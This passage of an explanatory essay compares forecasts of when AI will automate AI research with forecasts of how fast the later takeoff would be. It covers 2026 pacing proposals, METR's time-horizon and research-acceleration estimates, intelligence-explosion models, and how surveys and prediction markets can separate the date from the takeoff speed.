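OpenAI and the AI Futures Project can both be right, because they address different questions. Altman's argument is about the effect of making AGI arrive earlier than it otherwise would, while the correlation in the simulations is about what we should conclude if we saw AI arriving early. Similarly, fires attended by more fire engines tend to do more damage, even though sending another engine doesn't make the damage worse.

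Suppose AI research is either easy or hard. If it is easy, the Automated Coder arrives in 2028 and takeoff lasts a year. If it is hard, the coder arrives in 2036 and takeoff lasts four years. Now suppose governments could delay the coder by two years while the stock of chips continued to triple annually. The same square-root rule would give the following results:

| AI research is | Coder arrives without a delay | Takeoff | Coder arrives with a delay | Takeoff |
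|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2028 | 12 months | 2030 | 5 months |
| Hard | 2036 | 48 months | 2038 | 28 months |

According to the AI Futures Project, someone who sees the coder arrive in 2028 learns that research is easy and should expect a fast takeoff. But delaying AI doesn't change how hard the research is, and the delay makes takeoff shorter in both rows. Bringing the coder forward again would therefore make takeoff longer, as Altman argued.

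People preparing for AI who think the correlation is real should therefore treat signs that the Automated Coder is close as evidence that they will also have less time afterwards. People deciding whether to speed AI up or slow it down need to know what their decision would cause, and the correlation gives them no reason to expect that a delay would bring a slower takeoff.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* also distinguishes between AGI turning out to arrive early and someone making it arrive earlier, but reaches the opposite conclusion in each case. If AGI arrives early, a smaller training run was probably enough, so the company can run fewer copies and takeoff may be softer. But bringing AGI forward by spending more would probably make takeoff faster. According to a footnote, the first effect is a reason to be more optimistic if timelines turn out to be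 short, not an argument for shortening them.

People disagree about what an early arrival would reveal about takeoff speed and about what hastening AI would do to it, and the evidence doesn't settle either question. On the first, the correlation with ease of research seems the more convincing answer, because ease of research affects every stage of the process, whereas the number of copies is only one of several things that determine takeoff speed. The effect of hastening AI is harder to judge, because it depends on whether ideas or chips are scarce and on whether the people in a hurry would find better methods or mainly buy more hardware.

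### What the 2026 proposals would slow down

In 2026 many of the people who build AI began asking for its development to slow down, or for ways to "pace" it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that no one knew what pacing meant. He distinguished it from a pause and compared it to flattening a curve, where development speeds up when people are comfortable with the risks and slows down when they aren't. This doesn't settle whether to slow progress before or after takeoff starts. If takeoff starts with the Automated Coder, slower progress before that milestone delays takeoff, while slower progress afterwards makes it last longer.

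*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, was mostly about takeoff speed. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* (2026), the biggest question in the debate was whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. That process drives takeoff in the AI Futures Project's model.

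*The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, who signed the letter, as saying that most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. A limit like that would have no effect until AI had sped up progress a great deal. Suppose takeoff needs ten years' worth of research at today's pace. It would last one year at ten times that pace, but more than three years if governments held the pace to three times today's. The limit would change the start date only if progress exceeded it before takeoff began.

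Amodei's essay in September was less clear about this. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on alignment. He didn't say whether AI would reach those levels before it could automate coding, in which case he was asking for a later takeoff, or afterwards, in which case he was asking for a longer one. He thought AI's help with AI research was already starting to speed up progress drastically, which suggests that he wanted both.

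Amodei's plan had three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Evaluators don't themselves slow research, but they would let others check whether a company was keeping to a limit. Amodei also stressed that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress.

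In November, Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic committed to trying a 14-day version as an experiment. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much each version would delay two milestones.

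| Waiting period | AI automates all AI research | AI automates nearly all white-collar work | Time added between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | about 2 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 1.5–3 months |

The last column subtracts one median from another, so it is only a rough guide. It suggests that a waiting period would delay full automation of AI research and lengthen the period after it by similar amounts. Lifland assumed, generously, that companies would apply the longer waiting period to every small improvement from January 2027. He welcomed the idea but wanted a longer wait. He also estimated that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low.

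Limiting AI research to older models would slow progress most when progress is fastest. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) considered a rule that would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. If AI's research ability doubles every year, the newest model is about 1.7 times as good at research as a nine-month-old one. If it doubles every month, the newest model is 2^9 = 512 times as good. The rule would therefore hold research back only a little if takeoff is naturally slow, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose it.

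The same proposal would also require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. If research is held to a constant share of computing power, most of the delay would come at relatively low levels of capability. The AI Futures Project thought more of the delay should come later, when the risk is higher and AI can do more of the safety work. In principle, it preferred a limit on risk that independent assessors would enforce, such as less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month.

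By November, some of the project's contributors had become more wary of waiting until the risk was high to slow down. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compared this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge with brakes that might not work as well as expected. He also argued that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so pressure would probably lead assessors to approve models anyway. Even if a month of slowdown late in takeoff is worth several months earlier on, it may be wiser to secure the earlier months than to count on a later slowdown that might not happen.

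*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed limiting research that makes AI more capable to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027. Larsen and Dean roughly estimated that this would delay the rapid self-improvement of AI by a year. The cap would mainly postpone takeoff if it ended when that self-improvement began, but would lengthen takeoff if governments kept it in place. Capability research takes up 64% of a company's computing power in their illustrative breakdown of current use, so ending the cap overnight would let the company more than quadruple the computing power it gives this research. Larsen and Dean thought a year probably wasn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and wanted governments to use it to set up a more durable policy.

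A complete pause before takeoff raises the overhang problem most directly. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July, calls for cooperation between the United States and China. According to Semafor's *View*, an opinion article, the plan pauses frontier development for a couple of years while companies build more data centres to use existing AI. If computing power tripled each year, it would grow ninefold in two years. If no limit stayed in force after the pause, companies could use all the extra chips for research straight away, and takeoff might be considerably shorter than it would have been without the pause.

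Lifland wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thought making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei thought a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. They disagree more about how long safety research will take and whether China would agree to stop than about whether delay causes an overhang.

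OpenAI's position in 2026 was roughly what Altman had recommended in 2023, which was to reach powerful AI early and then slow down at critical moments. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until shared safety standards were in place. Pachocki thought that no company could responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer, but also that the need to build defences was the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly.

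Some policies that sound like slowdowns would affect neither the start of takeoff nor its length. If companies kept building new models at the same pace but released them later, capabilities would grow as quickly as before. For that reason, ChinaTalk doesn't count delayed release as pacing. The delay might help the United States keep its lead, since Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. But if companies used the unreleased models for their own research, takeoff could be well under way before anyone outside the companies noticed.

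## Which evidence bears on the date and which on the takeoff

People outside the AI companies know much more about when takeoff might start than about how long it will last. Benchmark scores, revenue and surveys of programmers show how good AI is now and how fast it is improving, and forecasters can extend those trends to the milestone that marks the start of takeoff. The length of takeoff depends on what happens to those trends after AI takes over AI research, which nobody has seen yet.

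New data can therefore move the two forecasts by very different amounts. Davidson's 2023 model originally projected that AI would automate the whole economy in about 2040. A forecaster later updated it with figures from 2024, when effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year instead of the original 2.5-fold, and also lowered the amount that AGI would need. These changes moved the date to about 2030, but shortened the step from 20% to 100% of tasks only from four years to two or three.

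### Time horizons

The best-known evidence on the date is the time horizon, a measure METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A one-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can only work for an hour.

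Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). That is a tenfold rise in 21 months, followed by an 18-fold rise in 14 months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about 10 times a year (doubling about every 3.6 months), up from about 3 times a year before 2024 (doubling about every 7.6 months).

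The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, but they can't keep up that pace once it takes up much of their computing power. If this expansion explains the faster trend, the trend isn't evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

Estimating a date from the horizon requires guessing how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. If it needs a working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must double 7.4 times from 12 hours. It would get there in mid-2028 if each doubling takes four months, and in mid-2030 if each takes seven. Needing ten working years instead of one would add 13 months at the faster rate.

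The starting point is uncertain too, because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it hard for METR to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR gave a range of 5 to 66 hours. If the doubling time is four months, that range alone puts the date anywhere from late 2027 to the end of 2028. Lee points out that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that every tenfold increase in task length adds the same difficulty. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 fell within that easy range. The correction makes later progress look more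 impressive by comparison, which is some reason to think the acceleration is real.

In November 2026 METR updated its chart in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Longer tasks make it possible to measure longer time horizons, but they are expensive to build and to time people on.

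Even a perfect measurement of the horizon would provide little evidence about takeoff. In the AI Futures Project's model, the horizon no longer affects the results once the Automated Coder arrives.

### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

The AI Futures Project's largest revision had little to do with new evidence. With Lifland's median settings, the model behind *AI 2027* put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The project's December 2025 model put it in December 2031, for these reasons:

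| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | about 2 years later |
| New estimates of other settings, mostly about time horizons | about 1 year later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year later |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | about 1 year later |

Only about seven months of the five years came from AI's horizons growing more slowly than the forecasters had expected. They used the stricter 80% horizon, the length of task that an AI completes four times out of five. The largest change corrected two mistakes. The old forecasting model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, and a bug exaggerated how much early AI would help.

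In 2026 the dates moved back the other way, starting with the AI Futures Project's April update. In August the project added two alternatives to time horizons, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Its simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is u now, and uplift minus one doubles every d months, the time until it reaches U is

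d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the doubling time was 5 months and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Reaching that level would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the coder would arrive in about May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would move the date up to late 2027, but staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

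All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The methods are not fully independent, because he chose the settings for all three and they share a model of how AI research works. The project also compared real events with the *AI 2027* scenario and judged that they were unfolding about 70–90% as fast.

In the same update, the forecasters also predicted a somewhat slower takeoff. They had realised that a company must train a new model before it can benefit from many software improvements, so they added the training time. No new measurement prompted this change. By November their dates had moved by years in both directions, but how to model takeoff remained an open question.

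### A model of the date alone

A forecast can include almost complete automation of AI research and still leave out takeoff, as Thomas Kwa's did in a February 2026 research note for METR. Kwa wanted a simpler model than the AI Futures Project's, and his has eight parameters where theirs has 33. He also thought their model depended too heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing that assumption alone could move its forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

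His main equation gives the rate at which AI software improves:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so if f is 90%, they can put ten times as much effort into each remaining task. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and computing power help, and β determines how much harder improvements become as software gets better.

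The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as computing power and software improve. Under Kwa's assumptions, effective compute has to grow between a thousandfold and about 240-million-fold for AI to go from automating half of research tasks to automating 99%. At the rates he assumed for early 2026, effective compute was growing 13-fold a year, so this would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. The full model also lets growth slow down and AI speed up research. Its median date for 99% automation is late 2032.

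In this model, automating 99% of the tasks lets people put 100 times as much effort into each remaining task. With α at about 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, that multiplies research output by only about 2.6. Most of the remaining growth in output comes from extra computing power and from automation beyond 99%. By 2035 most simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times the original research output.

Kwa says his model forecasts timelines and not takeoff because it treats coding and research taste as one skill. It therefore leaves out the further acceleration that superhuman taste causes in the AI Futures Project's model. He also assumes that AI never automates the last few tasks, and that progress can't keep accelerating unless its inputs do. His graphs show no intelligence explosion because he assumes there won't be one, and he warns that takeoff could be faster than they suggest.

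Kwa describes his model's parameters as educated guesses, and the work took about 15 hours. The model is still a useful check on the date because it does not use time horizons and makes deliberately cautious assumptions about automation. He expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

### When AI's help compounds

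A software intelligence explosion requires each doubling of AI software to take less time than the last, even with a fixed stock of chips. This speedup depends, as in the AI Futures Project's model, on whether AI's growing help in finding improvements outweighs the rising difficulty of finding them.

Davidson and Houlden combined these effects in one number, r, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates, and if r is below 1, it slows down. Each doubling takes

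2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p measures how much extra researchers working in parallel speed things up. Davidson and Houlden's median for p is 0.3. With that value, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last if r is 2.4, 3% less if r is 1.2, and 15% more if r is 0.6.

Their median for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they give about a 60% chance that progress will accelerate at first. They started with computer vision data, in which training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of researchers. They raised this figure to 2.8 because better software also makes AI more capable, and to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered it to 3 because experiments would no longer get more computing power every year, to 1.7 because there would be no new scale of hardware to explore, and to 1.2 because returns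 would probably worsen by 2030.

Several of these adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. Someone who accepted the same data but made slightly different judgements could conclude that progress will slow down, so the computer vision data aren't enough to determine whether there will be an explosion.

Their simulations start when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. Computing power then stays constant. The results were:

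| Progress at the recent overall rate | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

A large burst of progress doesn't require r to be above 1. Davidson and Houlden's median guess was that full automation would immediately make software progress eight times as fast. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so a year at that speed would bring four years' worth of overall progress, even if it never accelerated further. The size of this first jump may matter as much as whether the doublings get shorter. One source for their estimate of the jump was a survey of five researchers, whose answers ranged from a twofold to a twentyfold speed-up in overall progress.

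Software also has limits. Davidson and Houlden thought it could improve by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16 after full automation, and they assumed that r falls as software approaches the limit. They acknowledged that weaker AI may find many of the easy improvements first, which would leave fewer to find during takeoff.

### What companies' research showed in 2026

In May METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Six months later METR reported that something like this was happening at Anthropic.

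METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they estimated the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and very roughly attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

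Anthropic had already published lower figures. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its September report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The report on Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, partly because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. The three estimates come from different sets of models, so the increase from one to the next doesn't necessarily show a trend.

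METR said its estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because benchmarks mostly contain tasks with answers that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could be too low because progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. Employees using the newest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered their informal poll answers very weak evidence. Making individual employees more productive also doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

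Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research. He added that "it’s hard to say exactly how much" and that publishing the causes would help others go faster, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

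The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reached a more sceptical conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over the messy ones in real work.

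Naam and METR can both be right. AI that fails at long, messy projects can still save people a lot of time on the shorter tasks within them, and METR found that AI was mainly assisting Anthropic's researchers. Naam's data are a good reason to forecast a later date for an Automated Coder, which has to work without people, but they have less bearing on how quickly AI would improve after that.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another METR experiment, a small one that tested how well AI does AI research by itself. It was based on a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, they had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 on each further 1% improvement, but considered that number very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve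 on a recent record.

The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR compared the returns on different budgets and found that AI was better value than people only up to $3,300 at most, enough to buy about a 1.3% improvement from people. Beyond that, extra money achieved more when spent on human work. If AI research in general works this way, a company that adds huge amounts of AI labour will quickly get diminishing returns, and takeoff will be slower. But this was one contest, and newer models may do much better.

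Research taste matters even more for takeoff, but the evidence on it conflicts. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the tests useful. In August, however, Halstead cited unpublished early results from another group in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Because of that group's work, Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves. AI may judge well when an experiment soon shows who was right but badly when that takes months. Takeoff would then depend on how much of AI research has such slow feedback.

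### What rapid progress implies

The safest conclusion to draw from METR's finding is the one many people drew, that powerful AI will arrive sooner than they had expected. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Zvi thought a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, less than a year away.

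By a rough calculation, AI's effect on research is close to the schedule in *AI 2027*. If the overall pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times its old rate. *AI 2027* attributes half of progress to computing power. If that half continued at its old pace, software progress must be about 2.6 times as fast as before, which is between the scenario's multipliers for early 2026 (1.5) and January 2027 (3). AI's ability to finish long tasks appears further behind the schedule in Naam's data.

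Whether takeoff has begun depends on which milestone marks its start. It hasn't begun by the AI Futures Project's definition, because companies still need human coders, or by Christiano's test, because world output hasn't doubled in four years. If takeoff starts when AI first makes AI research noticeably faster, it arguably began in late 2025 or 2026. Cotra thought Anthropic had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, but that threshold is for deciding what precautions the company takes. None of these answers shows when superintelligence will follow.

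It is much harder to conclude that takeoff will be fast. Suppose the pace of progress at Anthropic took 12 months to double, from October 2025 to October 2026. If each further doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, the pace will reach four times its October 2025 level in June 2027. If each takes 1.2 times as long, it will reach that level in December 2027. Both possibilities fit everything that METR observed. An estimate with a range as wide as 1.3 to 3 times might not distinguish them even next summer.

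A second doubling wouldn't settle the matter either, because Anthropic's stock of chips is still growing and a software intelligence explosion has to continue without new chips. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. Infobae notes that this finding covered the next 12 months and that METR wasn't confident in it. The correlation between early arrival and fast takeoff adds only weak evidence.

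Some people argue the opposite, that smooth progress so far supports gradualism. AI went from writing simple functions to doing hours of programming without a sudden leap to superintelligence. Those who expected a sudden takeoff reply that they predicted a leap only once AI could do AI research on its own, which no system can do yet. One of them conceded that the smoothness had mildly surprised him, but thought it had little to do with the old debate.

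The reply is right about most of the past decade, when AI contributed little to AI research, but it is less convincing about 2026. METR's estimate, if correct, supports Christiano's view that AI would greatly speed up AI research before taking it over, a view Yudkowsky doubted. But the estimate isn't evidence for a long takeoff, because in Christiano's own example further doublings followed within months.

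The evidence on world output points the other way. Some people who think AI is already speeding up its own development expect Christiano's economic prediction to fail, because too little time remains for output to double over four years. His account of how AI research would speed up may still be correct even if the economy changes suddenly.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't expect much evidence about takeoff speeds within the next year. He thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than measurements of its parameters. He was too pessimistic about getting evidence on the years before full automation. Within 11 months METR had estimated how much AI was speeding up one company's research and begun to test AI's judgement and the returns on its labour.

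He was largely right about the later part of takeoff. No one has measured whether doublings get shorter when AI does all the research, and in August the project forecast a slower takeoff because it had improved its modelling. METR did examine what might hold back further acceleration at Anthropic, but Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted that analysis.

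## How to ask about and report the two quantities separately

Suppose a survey asks, "Will there be a fast takeoff by 2035?" One forecaster gives a 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2035 and a 70% chance that takeoff is fast if it does, so her answer is 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%. Most readers would take that to mean she doubts takeoff will be fast, but she thinks a fast takeoff is more than twice as likely as a slow one if AGI arrives by then. The other 72% consists of a 60% chance that AGI arrives after 2035 or never, and a 12% chance that it arrives by 2035 and takes off slowly.

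Another forecaster is 80% sure that AGI will arrive in time but gives a fast takeoff only a 35% chance if it does, so he also answers 28%. The survey would record the two as agreeing, although they disagree about both the date and the speed.

*When will a fast take-off scenario occur*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, counts a takeoff as fast if superintelligence follows AGI within six months and causes major social, political or environmental change within those six months. Traders put the chance of "Before 2030" at 42% and the chance of "After 2030 / Never" at 76%. These can't both be right, since the two answers exclude each other, and neither covers 2030 itself. Even consistent prices would do little to separate traders' views on timelines from their views on takeoff speed. A trader might buy "After 2030 / Never" because she expects no AGI, a takeoff of two years, little change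 in the first months of superintelligence, or exactly this kind of takeoff in 2033.

### Three questions instead of one

It is better to ask about each quantity by itself and then ask how one depends on the other. With AGI and superintelligence both defined, a survey could use these questions:

1. When will AGI first exist? Give the dates by which you think it has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the chance that it never will.
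2. If AGI does come to exist, how long will it then take until superintelligence exists? Give the lengths in the same way, and the chance that superintelligence never follows.
3. What would your answer to question 2 be if AGI arrived before 2030? What would it be if AGI arrived after 2040?

The 70% in the opening example is closest to an answer to question 3, because it is conditional on AGI arriving by 2035. The forecaster may have a different view of a takeoff that begins in 2045, which the original survey gave her no way to express. Question 2 also lets people who think AGI is very unlikely say what would follow if they were wrong. Without it, a survey's takeoff forecasts would come mainly from people who expect AGI.

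The chance of "never" matters because leaving it out can move a median by years. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 40% chance of existing by 2038, a 50% chance by 2045 and an 80% chance of ever existing. Her median is 2045. But if she answers a survey on the assumption that AGI will exist at some point, her median is 2038, because 40% is half of 80%. A newspaper that compared her answers to surveys with and without this assumption could wrongly report that her forecast had moved by seven years.

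Questions should also keep their meaning until someone can answer them. The 2025 forecasting survey that Epoch AI analysed included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion from medium to high. OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its risk framework in April, so the question ended without an answer. A takeoff question that depends on when a company announces AGI could fail in the same way.

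The same survey also gave respondents an outdated starting point. It put the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies at $4.7 billion, based partly on figures from August 2024. By the end of that year, the total was about $6.4 billion. Someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $14.1 billion from the survey's figure and $19.2 billion from the year-end figure. Surveys about takeoff often include an estimate of how much AI currently speeds up research, which can go out of date even faster.

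### How a deadline selects short takeoffs

A survey that asks about the two quantities separately can still mislead if it asks only about cases in which both AGI and superintelligence arrive before some date. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the ten years from 2028 to 2037, and takeoff is equally likely to last one year or eight, whatever the arrival date. If the survey asks only about cases in which superintelligence exists by 2038, all ten arrival years qualify when takeoff lasts one year, but only the first three qualify when it lasts eight. Short takeoffs therefore make up 10 of the 13 qualifying cases, or 77%, although their chance across all cases is 50%.

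An earlier deadline makes this worse. With a deadline of 2032, every qualifying case is a one-year takeoff. "If we get superintelligence by 2032, how long will it have taken from AGI?" is a reasonable question for someone planning for that situation, but the answer isn't a general forecast of takeoff speed. Davidson's probabilities have much less of this problem, because he assumed only that AGI arrives by 2100 and set no deadline for what follows.

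### Why the joint forecast matters

Suppose a forecaster gives an early arrival a 50% chance and a fast takeoff a 50% chance. These numbers are compatible with very different expectations. If she thinks that a fast takeoff has an 80% chance after an early arrival, her joint forecast is:

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | 40% | 10% |
| Late arrival | 10% | 40% |

If she thinks that the arrival date makes no difference, a fast takeoff has a 50% chance after an early arrival, and her joint forecast is:

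| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | 25% | 25% |
| Late arrival | 25% | 25% |

And if she gives a fast takeoff only a 20% chance after an early arrival, it is:

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | 10% | 40% |
| Late arrival | 40% | 10% |

The chance of an early and fast takeoff, which leaves the least time to prepare, is four times as high in the 80% case as in the 20% case. If AGI arrived early, the forecaster would raise her chance of a fast takeoff from 50% to 80% in the first case and lower it to 20% in the second. Someone who believes the correlation in the AI Futures Project's simulations would choose something like the 80% table, while someone who worries mainly about compute overhang might choose the 20% one.

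Without the joint forecast we also can't work out when superintelligence is likely to arrive. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving in 2028 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2040, and takeoff has a 60% chance of lasting one year and a 40% chance of lasting ten. The median arrival is 2028 and the median takeoff is one year, which add up to 2029. If the two are independent, the possibilities are:

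| AGI | Takeoff | Superintelligence | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 year | 2029 | 36% |
| 2028 | 10 years | 2038 | 24% |
| 2040 | 1 year | 2041 | 24% |
| 2040 | 10 years | 2050 | 16% |

The median is 2038, when the chance that superintelligence exists first reaches 50%. That is nine years later than the sum. The sum would be right only if at least five in six early arrivals led to the one-year takeoff, which would give superintelligence at least a 50% chance of existing by 2029.

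Forecasters who use simulations already have a joint forecast, because every simulated future contains both an arrival date and a takeoff length. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, for example, Brendan Halstead's settings gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He thought these were too confident, so he lowered them to 60% and 80% by reweighting the simulations rather than shifting all the dates. By rough arithmetic, each simulation in which the coder arrives by 2030 now counts about 0.86 times as much as before, and each one in which it arrives after 2035 counts about twice as much.

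This method changes the arrival forecast but keeps each takeoff paired with its original arrival date, so it preserves any link between them. Halstead then capped the takeoff length at two, five or ten years in three quarters of the simulations, because the model leaves out faster hardware research. In a quarter of the simulations, he set a minimum of six months to allow for unforeseen delays.

People who don't use simulations can fill in a two-by-two table like the ones above. Its four probabilities, which add up to 100%, give both separate forecasts and show how they are related.

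### AGI and superintelligence on Metaculus

Metaculus, an online platform that combines the forecasts of its users, has separate questions about the date of AGI and the time from AGI to superintelligence. In late October 2026 their answers were:

| Question | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| When will the first "weakly general" AI exist? | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
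| When will the first "general" AI exist? | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| How many months from weak AGI to superintelligence? | 28 months | 8 to 117 months |

Both date questions ask when someone will have "devised, tested, and publicly announced" the system. This wording makes them easier to settle, but the announcement may come well after the system exists. If a company used an AGI in secret for six months, the recorded arrival date would be six months too late, and a takeoff measured from the announcement would be six months too short.

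The tests that an AI must pass also affect the date. Matuschak quotes the conditions for one of the platform's AGI questions in his public notes. A single system, rather than a collection of specialised programs, must pass all the tests. It must also be able to explain its reasoning and report its progress, including while it assembles a physical model. AI could therefore take over all the research at an AI company before it met these conditions, and the takeoff would already be well under way by the AI Futures Project's definition.

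Adding the median gap of 28 months to the median weak AGI date of September 2027 gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median date for general AI. This contradiction seems to come mostly from adding medians. If we treat the weak AGI date and the gap as independent and estimate their full distributions from the quartiles, the median for superintelligence is around 2032. The two questions were also answered by different groups of people. About 1,800 users had forecast the date of weak AGI, but only 357 had forecast the gap.

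The Metaculus question about the gap, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), is set to close in 2150 and be settled by 2200, so the deadline does little to favour short takeoffs. The longest answer available is "more than 600 months", which held 12% of the combined forecast in July 2025, according to Metaculus. Someone who expects a 60-year takeoff and someone who expects no superintelligence at all would both put their probability there, so the question can't distinguish between them.

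A companion question replaces superintelligent AI with a superintelligent "oracle". In October 2025 its median was 22.4 months, compared with 32.6 months for casens' question. Two questions with the same start milestone can thus give quite different takeoff lengths because they describe the end milestone differently.

Since the platform asks about the date and the gap separately, we can see that they don't move together:

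| | Median date of weak AGI | Median gap to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
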